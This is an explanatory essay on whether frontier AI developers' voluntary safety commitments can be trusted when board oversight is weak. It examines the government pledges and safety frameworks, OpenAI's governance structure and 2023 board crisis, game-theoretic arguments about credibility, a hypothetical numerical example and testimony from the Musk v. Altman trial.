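# Whether frontier AI developers' safety commitments can be trusted when internal governance is weak

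## What have AI developers promised, and who inside them can enforce it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train some of the most capable AI models in existence. Since the late 2010s they have published many safety commitments, which state what they will and will not do to limit harm from those models. These range from a sentence about a company's purpose to long policies on when to stop training a model. Companies made most of them voluntarily, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary measures. The people best placed to insist on a promise when it becomes inconvenient therefore tend to be inside the company. Internal governance means these people and the rules that let them oversee, correct or remove management.

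The subject drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Some critics hold that a promise only a board can enforce is worth little once that board is divided, misinformed or overridden. Others answer that employees, courts and regulators can still hold a company to a public promise. Judging between these views requires knowing what the companies promised and what their directors could do to enforce it.

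### Four kinds of promise

Mission statements are usually the vaguest safety commitments. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. These commitments are too vague for anyone to say when OpenAI has broken them. The Charter also makes a much more specific commitment. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. However, OpenAI would decide which project qualifies, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

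A company can rewrite its mission statement on its own. OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2021 described a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that by 2024 OpenAI had cut the description to a single sentence that mentions neither safety nor financial return. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left out the Charter's clause about helping a rival and wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts". Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, considers the clause to have survived it. Outsiders can't tell from the two texts which one OpenAI would follow.

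Pledges to governments are more concrete. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. They promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it elsewhere. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to prioritise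 research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

These eight commitments differ in precision. A company either has a bounty programme for reported flaws or doesn't, but "empowering trust and safety teams", a phrase from the commitment on societal risks, has no obvious point of completion. Wang and colleagues first had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because they couldn't tell from the original wording when a company had done enough. On average, they found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. They also note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the companies, and that the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of compliance outside the commitment on public reporting, so a company could guard its model weights badly for years without readers of its website finding out.

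Where the July text mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release model after model without those commitments applying. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the July text contains no procedure for amending them or withdrawing.

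In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained a stricter pledge. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu.ai of China, and others had joined by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, commits each company to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not bring the risk below the threshold, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

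However, much of the judgement stays with the company. It sets the thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publicly explains the change. It may also withhold details that would increase the risk if published, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Outsiders can easily check that a framework exists and contains thresholds, but only people with access to the test results can assess whether the company judged a particular model honestly.

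Reactions to the pledge already included both sides of the later argument. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The signatories also promised to maintain internal accountability frameworks and give them "sufficient resources", so a company that under-resources its internal overseers breaks that promise even if it keeps the others.

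A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks are in form the most specific kind of promise, because they consist of if-then rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an early comparison of three such policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short, along with rules on when to test a model. It found much less on enforcement, where the three developers expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

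A developer can revise the framework it wrote, and METR expected revisions as understanding of the risks improved. Outsiders can tell that a developer has loosened a rule by comparing versions, but they can learn that it skipped a test only if it admits this or an employee speaks up.

Some commitments consist of a single pledge of resources or conduct. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment in two areas, one of them health. Altman later wrote that the Foundation's resources would also help society withstand new risks from AI, and only that kind of spending makes the pledge a safety commitment. A pledge of money is easy to check in principle by adding up the published grants, but it is only as firm as its deadline and its definition of what counts. The directors who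 control the money can spend it later or on something else.

### What directors do, and whom they serve

Inside a company, the board of directors has the final say on nearly all of these promises. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and pay, and guides the largest strategic decisions, while managers run the company day to day. Directors have fiduciary duties, the legal duties of people who look after others' interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. For nonprofit boards, Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid*, written by a management expert, adds a duty of obedience, which binds directors to the organisation's mission.

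In an ordinary company, directors answer to stockholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a typical technology start-up, in which venture capital firms buy preferred shares, take seats on the board and often hold most of the votes. The people who supervise management are therefore largely those who gain if the company grows quickly.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve the purposes in its founding document, and a state attorney general can step in if they don't.

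A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose. Accounts differ on how much this demands. The Digital Planet article says the board of such a company "may consider" people other than its owners. OpenAI, which has run its business through a public benefit corporation since October 2025, says in *Our structure* that such a corporation is "required to advance its stated mission". Fan and Nguyen take a position between the two. They read the statute as requiring directors to weigh the public benefit without fixing its weight, so directors can weigh it and still side with the stockholders. Fan and Nguyen also doubt that stockholder lawsuits would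 do much to protect the public purpose when the harm is a possible future danger from AI and nobody has yet lost money.

### OpenAI's structure before 2023

OpenAI tried to combine a nonprofit's purpose with a company's access to capital. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars, largely for computing power and staff, so they created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any return above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

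Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, traced how the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business. The nonprofit owned a small company that ran OpenAI LP as its general partner and also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI warned investors that the business might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one, and that they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board, and Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business, told Fortune (2023) that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

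OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

So the directors had no duty to maximise anyone's return, but it is a little less clear to whom they did owe their duties. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) suggests that strong public statements like this may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided to dismiss Altman. Aprill and colleagues give a narrower answer, that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit corporation in light of its charitable purposes. The difference matters for enforcement because attorneys general oversee charities, whereas humanity at large has no procedure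 for holding a board to account. *Not For Private Gain* also points out that the for-profit company's duty to put the mission first came from its operating agreement. Because OpenAI had created that duty by contract, a new contract could remove it.

### Four faults

Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most carefully designed structure is "for naught" unless the directors fulfil their duties. Governance is weak if the overseers lack information, independence, staff or the power to enforce their decisions, and a board may lack only one of these.

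The most basic obstacle to enforcement by a board is missing information, since directors know mainly what managers tell them. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman said the dismissal had confused him and caught him off guard. Whether or not the board's allegation was true, directors cannot enforce a promise to test a model if they never learn that the test was never run.

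A director is not independent if he or she stands to gain from the conduct he or she should restrain. Reid Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was among the investors, and he left in 2023 over potential conflicts with his other investments. Fan and Nguyen list several such cases and add some directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes people who worry about dangers from advanced AI. Adding those ties seems to stretch the idea, because a director who has them may misjudge what is good for the business but has, if anything, an extra reason to make sure the company keeps its safety promises.

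Even informed and independent directors need staff to read test results and ask follow-up questions. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that most of its staff worked for the partnership, which employed around 100 people. The nonprofit governed the partnership and ran educational programmes. It appears that anyone with the expertise to check the company's work for the board would usually have been one of the company's own employees.

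OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive but not the power to make the dismissal last. After they dismissed him, investors and employees objected, and the decision was reversed within a week. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the board lacked the means to check a dominant chief executive.

The faults endanger some promises more than others. A company whose board has no staff may still keep a promise to publish a report on each new model, because outsiders will notice if the report fails to appear. But a promise to withhold a dangerous model needs directors who hear about the danger in time and can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead. It is therefore better to judge each promise separately than to ask whether a company with weak governance can be trusted. Suppose an observer has read a promise, knows what the company would lose by keeping it, and has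 estimated the chance that the company will keep it. The question is how much that estimate should fall when the observer learns that the company's overseers have one of these faults.

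## Why would weak governance make a safety promise less believable?

Sceptics sometimes go from OpenAI's troubles to a general conclusion in one step. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, treated the board turmoil at OpenAI as having "highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation". That step skips several premises, and a reader may accept some of them and reject others. Written out, the sceptical argument runs like this:

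1. Outsiders cannot see most of what a developer does.
2. Making a promise costs the developer almost nothing.
3. Keeping it will sometimes be expensive.
4. When it is, the developer will keep the promise only if someone who wants it kept can overrule management.
5. At a developer with weak governance, nobody can.

If all five hold, a safety promise from a developer with weak governance shows what its managers want people to believe but is poor evidence of what they will do.

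Outsiders see little partly because the people best able to judge a model mostly work for the company that built it. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted third party to tell them how large those risks are. The commentary says that outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, along with the big audit firms, have much of the necessary skill, but that no system requires or rewards independent evaluation. If that is right, lack of access limits what outsiders can see more than a shortage of experts does, and access is easier to fix.

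Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, told US senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) about a gap between the discussion inside leading AI companies and public discussion. Employees could narrow the gap by speaking up, but they may risk their jobs if they do. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing.

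Safety promises are easy to make, whether or not the speaker intends to keep them. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He may well mean it, but a chief executive who intended to release every model on schedule could give the same interview, so the interview doesn't help anyone tell whether he does. Promises about governance are just as easy to make. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?*, counted this among the promises that OpenAI had not kept by May 2024.

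Keeping a safety promise is usually easy, but it gets harder when it means losing money, time or competitive position, for instance when a worrying test result arrives a week before a launch and a rival has just released a similar model. In an SRF interview, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that companies such as Google skipped internal safety procedures after ChatGPT came out so that they could release something similar quickly. She gave no documents in the interview to support this.

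The fourth premise is the easiest to contest, because managers might keep a promise even if no one forces them to. The theory behind the argument helps show when that is likely.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows a fact that bears on a decision a receiver must make. Their interests partly differ, and the sender may say anything.

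Their model fits a developer and a regulator fairly well. Suppose the safety of a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number, but the regulator has to decide how much freedom to give the developer, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety, while the developer wants slightly more freedom than that, by an amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the freedom given and the freedom it wanted.

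Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the regulator believed exact reports, a developer whose model had a safety of 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator can work this out, so it won't believe exact reports. But the developer can credibly report whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the regulator then answers with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an answer of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Developers with lower numbers prefer the lower answer and those with higher numbers prefer the higher one, so none of them has a reason to lie.

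The developer can make at most *N* distinguishable statements, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. If *b* is 0.1, *N* is two. Once *b* reaches 0.25, *N* is one, so every developer sends the same message and the regulator learns nothing from it.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a receiver can still learn something from an interested party's unenforced statements if their interests are close enough. One way governance matters is by changing *b*, the gap between those interests. Directors who care about the mission and control what the company publishes would make *b* smaller, while a chief executive who answers only to investors probably makes it larger. If management wants as much public trust as possible whatever the facts are, the developer's statements about its own safety carry no information.

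### Credible commitment

A promise is also harder to judge than a report about a finished model, because it concerns the future. A chief executive may sincerely intend to withhold a dangerous model, then find two years later that withholding it would let a rival take the market. Knowing that he was sincere when he made the promise wouldn't help much in predicting whether he would keep it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, and would mean it, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution was for the victim to give the kidnapper a way to hurt him later, such as a secret that could be used for blackmail. He made the same point about companies. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company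 that can be sued can borrow money and sign contracts because others have grounds to believe its promises.

England's Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and repaid late or on changed terms, as Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Because the king could alter the rules, lenders had little reason to trust his promise to repay, and he had trouble borrowing. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the crown lost much of its influence over the courts. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a war with France. North and Weingast attributed this growth largely to the new limits on the crown, which made its promises to repay more believable.

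A developer that wrote its own safety framework, and can rewrite it, is in some ways like a Stuart king who could default on his debts. After 1688, Parliament could stop the crown from defaulting, so lenders didn't need the new monarchs to be more honest than the old ones. North and Weingast also stressed that people with wealth to lend were represented in Parliament, so Parliament wanted the debts paid. At an AI company, the people most able to overrule a chief executive are often investors, and many of them gain from a quick release. A board that can dismiss the chief executive but shares his interest in speed would make his promises to investors more credible without making his safety promises more credible.

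### Decoupling

Both of those theories assume that somebody calculates whether to keep a promise. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a process that doesn't require this calculation. They argued that organisations adopt many policies and departments because the outside world expects a respectable organisation to have them. A policy may fit badly with the actual work, so staff carry on as before while the policy stays in place for outside audiences. This is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan thought that such organisations also tend to avoid close inspection, because an inspector would find the gap, and rely on everyone's good faith instead.

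A company can break a safety promise without anyone lying, so an observer who looked only for dishonest executives would miss the problem. The people who write a safety framework may believe in it, while the team preparing a release is responsible for meeting the release date and regards the framework as someone else's job. Google's conduct after ChatGPT's release, as Toner describes it, would be an example, since the company had safety procedures but bypassed them when they took too long.

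Decoupling also makes some evidence less useful. A decoupled company would still publish a framework, set up a committee and write a long report about a model. Evidence that a test result delayed a launch is much harder to produce for show.

### A person or a structure?

Public arguments about trust in OpenAI often mix the claim that Altman misleads people with the claim that nobody should have to depend on his honesty, or any other single person's.

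Marcus (2026) makes the claim about character most bluntly. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, the first of his four reasons for alarm about the company was "Sam Altman cannot be trusted." In *Sam Altman’s greed and dishonesty are finally catching up to him*, Marcus argued that someone who is not consistently candid should not run a company with so much power to affect the world. He cites OpenAI's broken promises and reporting in The New Yorker as evidence. Later, in a sworn deposition in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, alleged that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the internal board that reviewed the safety of releases (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

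People close to OpenAI have disputed this picture of Altman. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after his return, answered earlier critics in May 2024 by defending him as "highly forthcoming". In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who himself distrusts Altman, judged the New Yorker article mostly fair, but thought it was written to make events look suspicious and that its framing was sometimes more of a "gotcha" than he would have liked.

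Some of the evidence may also have an innocent explanation. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Toner's complaint that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Altman has suggested that the release did not seem important enough to report beforehand, and OpenAI had already offered the underlying technology to developers for months. If he is right, nobody deceived the board, but it still did not know in advance about one of the industry's most consequential product launches.

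In May 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote about profit incentives in The Economist. They argued that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not secure the public good without proper regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). OpenAI was a favourable case for self-governance, at least on paper, because its directors had no duty to maximise anyone's return. If profit incentives could overcome that arrangement, companies with ordinary boards have even less protection against them.

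Toner repeated the structural claim in a November 2026 interview with The Verge's podcast Decoder. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports her saying that her position on Altman's trustworthiness was clear and that she would "of course" vote the same way again. But she added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures and wants more people with more perspectives involved. If Anyone Builds It's *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* raises a similar doubt about any plan to survive advanced AI that could fail because of Altman or one other company head. Even Altman has apparently accepted the point, since according to thezvi he used to answer no when asked whether people could trust him.

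To show that Altman misleads people, a critic has to settle disputed conversations from years ago. The claim about weak governance would hold even if he had told the truth in all of them. It also applies to all developers, including those whose leaders have good reputations, whereas the claim about his character applies only where he works. A board could address concerns about his character by appointing a new chief executive, but that person would inherit the same powers. Fixing weak governance requires giving someone else a say. Fan and Nguyen, for example, propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board.

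Journalists and critics have reason to prefer the claim about character because it makes a better story. Executives may prefer it too. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that talk about technology executives' opinions and moral character helps them because it replaces talk about regulating their companies.

Marcus often starts with a leader's character and ends with governance structure. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asked readers whether they would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack, and suggested that Altman's decisions might need outside review. In his 2024 essay, Marcus wrote that most governments lack the expertise to review such decisions alone and are exposed to heavy lobbying, so he wanted independent scientists involved as well.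 This complicates the structural argument, because an outside overseer can be weak in the same ways as the board.

Toner told SRF that the board did not get the information it needed to do its job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. A second source of information would protect directors from a chief executive who is dishonest or who honestly misjudges what is worth mentioning.

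### A worked example

Weak governance should lower an observer's confidence in a safety promise to the extent that weakly governed developers keep their promises less often than well-governed ones. Nobody has measured this difference well enough to give figures, so the numbers here are invented only to illustrate the reasoning.

In a hypothetical example, a "checked" developer has someone inside who can stop management, and it keeps a costly promise 90% of the time. An "unchecked" developer has no such person and keeps a costly promise 30% of the time. If an observer cannot tell which kind a developer is and considers both equally likely, the chance that it keeps a costly promise is the average of the two rates, or 60%.

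| What the observer learns | Odds, checked to unchecked | Chance of keeping the next costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 60% |
| The developer publishes a promise | 1 to 1 | 60% |
| An attempt at oversight fails | 1 to 4 | 42% |
| It keeps one costly promise | 3 to 4 | 56% |
| It keeps a second | 9 to 4 | 72% |

Publishing the promise doesn't change the estimate, because both kinds of developer would publish it. This is the simplest form of what game theorists call cheap talk. If checked developers were twice as likely to make the promise, the odds would become 2 to 1 and the estimate would rise to about 70%. For that to happen, the promise would have to be one that unchecked developers don't want to make, such as giving an outsider the right to stop a release. Schelling would presumably advise a developer that wanted to be believed to make promises of that kind.

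Next, the observer hears that directors tried to restrain management and lost. If this is four times as likely to happen at an unchecked developer, the odds that the developer is checked become 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. The new estimate is a fifth of 90% plus four fifths of 30%, which is 42%. The news about governance has therefore lowered the estimate by 18 percentage points. The estimate stays above 30% because directors at a checked developer sometimes lose too, perhaps because they chose a bad moment or had a poor case.

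The developer then publicly keeps two difficult promises. A checked developer has a 90% chance of keeping each one, and an unchecked developer has a 30% chance, so each kept promise triples the odds that the developer is checked, from 1:4 to 3:4 and then to 9:4. The chance that it is checked is now 9 in 13, or about 69%. The estimated chance that it will keep another such promise is about 72%, which is higher than before the failed attempt at oversight.

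A broken promise can lower trust faster than a kept one raises it. A checked developer breaks a promise 10% of the time and an unchecked one 70%, so a single breach divides the odds that a developer is checked by seven. If the chance that a developer would keep its next promise had risen to 72%, one breach would lower it to about 45%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave outsiders similar advice when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. His advice is notable because a new overseer might have been expected to offer his own presence on the board as reassurance.

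Judging a developer by two promises it kept is harder than the arithmetic makes it look. The observer has to see that the developer kept them, and if the sceptic's first premise is right, outsiders usually can't. The two cases also have to be separate evidence: if the developer delayed two releases during the same quiet month, when no rival was close, the second delay adds little to the first. And the developer must have had to give up something valuable to keep each promise. Postponing a minor product twice is almost no evidence of whether it would withhold its most valuable model.

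### Where the argument is open to challenge

A boardroom fight may have nothing to do with safety, since directors also fall out over money, personalities and how information is shared. At OpenAI, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's account. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, replied that Taylor and Summers were attacking a strawman, the idea that an immediate safety concern had led to Altman's dismissal. The old board had complained about his candour. One source cited by Fan and Nguyen blamed a clash of cultures between Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who favoured commercialisation, and others who favoured the nonprofit mission.

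The objection weakens the inference but doesn't remove it. A fight about candour shows whether the directors can enforce a decision, even if it reveals little about how much management cares about safety. A board that cannot remove a chief executive for misleading it would probably have no more success in stopping him from releasing a model. An observer learns less from some disputes, for example if the directors lose because staff think the board behaved incompetently, but those staff would have supported a better-explained decision. If the failed attempt were only twice as likely at an unchecked developer, the estimate in the example would fall to 50% instead of 42%.

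An open fight can even count in a developer's favour, because it shows that someone tried to enforce the mission. Another company may look calm only because its directors never ask a difficult question. Suppose that failed attempts become public at 5% of checked developers and 20% of unchecked ones, which keeps the ratio at four to one. Seeing no fight then raises the estimate from 60% to only about 63%. The absence of a scandal is therefore very weak evidence of good governance, and it is a mistake to treat it as proof.

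However, Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board when Altman returned, so their willingness to act is not evidence that the directors who replaced them would do the same. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board removed Altman. The new directors knew this and may hesitate to try again. The remaining question is whether OpenAI afterwards gave its directors better information or more power.

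The strongest objection is that managers can keep promises without being forced to, because some believe in the mission and others want to protect the company's reputation. Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both showed signs of giving something up voluntarily. thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described unilateral steps the company had taken towards the legislation he wants. OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data and staff. Neither move seems to have come from directors overruling a chief executive.

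If conviction and reputation led unchecked developers in the example to keep 80% of their costly promises instead of 30%, the starting estimate would be 85%. A failed attempt at oversight would lower it only to 82%, so governance would hardly matter. Sceptics and optimists therefore disagree largely about how much less often unchecked developers keep such promises than checked ones, and each side could accept every other premise without changing its mind.

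The gap is probably fairly large. Outsiders can't see a person's conviction until keeping a promise requires a sacrifice, and the company loses that conviction when the person leaves. Concern for reputation is a stronger safeguard, but it protects only promises whose breach people would notice, and outsiders usually don't notice a skipped internal test. It also works best when a company expects to need its reputation for a long time. A manager who thinks the next model could decide the race has less reason to worry about the company's later reputation, and that is when the strictest safety promises are supposed to apply.

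Embedded evaluators still help somewhat. They make breaches easier to notice, which gives managers who care about their reputation more reason to keep the developer's commitments. How much they help depends on whether the developer can remove them when they find something inconvenient.

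## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show about its safety promises?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they no longer trusted. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The people involved still disagree about whether the dismissal had anything to do with safety, and about whether Altman had told the directors the truth about how OpenAI reviewed its models. Much of the best evidence became public only in April and May 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation and several of those involved testified in a lawsuit.

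### The five days

OpenAI's board had shrunk to six people by then. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora. Reid Hoffman and two more directors had left earlier in the year, so four votes were a majority. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or a warning.

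On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used that power to remove Altman as chief executive, giving him a few minutes' notice on a video call. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board wrote in its public statement that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

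Investors quickly pressed for Altman's return, reportedly including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Thrive was preparing to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. On Sunday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated talks, but the board appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive instead of reinstating Altman. Late that day Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, according to Fortune (2023).

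OpenAI's employees, who could now get jobs elsewhere, threatened in a letter on Monday to resign unless the board did. Of the 770 employees, 745 signed it, a higher count than Fan and Nguyen give. Sutskever signed too, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. OpenAI reinstated Altman on 22 November under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became its chair, the economist Larry Summers joined, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

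The letter is weaker evidence of what employees thought about safety than the number of signatures suggests. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Neither reason implies confidence in Altman, but both help explain why the directors lost, since even people who shared their worries concluded that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

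Six months earlier, in written testimony to the US Senate, Altman had described OpenAI as an entirely independent company that Microsoft "does not control". This was accurate about voting power, because Microsoft had no seat on the board. But Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's leaders and staff over a weekend, and OpenAI's directors could not vote to prevent it.

The directors also weakened their own position. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale, the law firm it hired to review the events, found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. During the crisis, Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. A better explanation might have kept some staff on their side, but probably not enough, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would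 still have given employees reasons to leave.

### Sworn evidence from a lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. He also sued Microsoft. The trial, Musk v. Altman, began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Many of the people involved in Altman's dismissal testified under oath. Their testimony is more reliable than podcast interviews or anonymous quotations because witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, though they can still be mistaken. Musk's side also chose which witnesses to call in support of his case, and jurors saw Murati, Toner and McCauley only on video.

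The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit on 18 May because he had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled his board. The judge had also ruled that existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its safety promises or that the testimony its critics cite is true.

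Musk told the court that AI had to be kept away from people trying to make money from it. OpenAI answered that he had been content with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also owns a competitor, xAI, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'* (2026) noted that he stood to gain by hindering OpenAI's commercial plans. Campbell, a witness called by Musk's lawyers, testified that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

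Most other witnesses had interests of their own:

| Witness | Role in the events of 2023 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | Directors who voted to dismiss Altman | They were defending their own decision, and lost their seats over it |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director who voted for the dismissal, then signed the letter | He has since founded a rival AI company |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, briefly interim chief executive | She has since founded a rival AI company |
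| Shivon Zilis | Director until earlier in 2023 | She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
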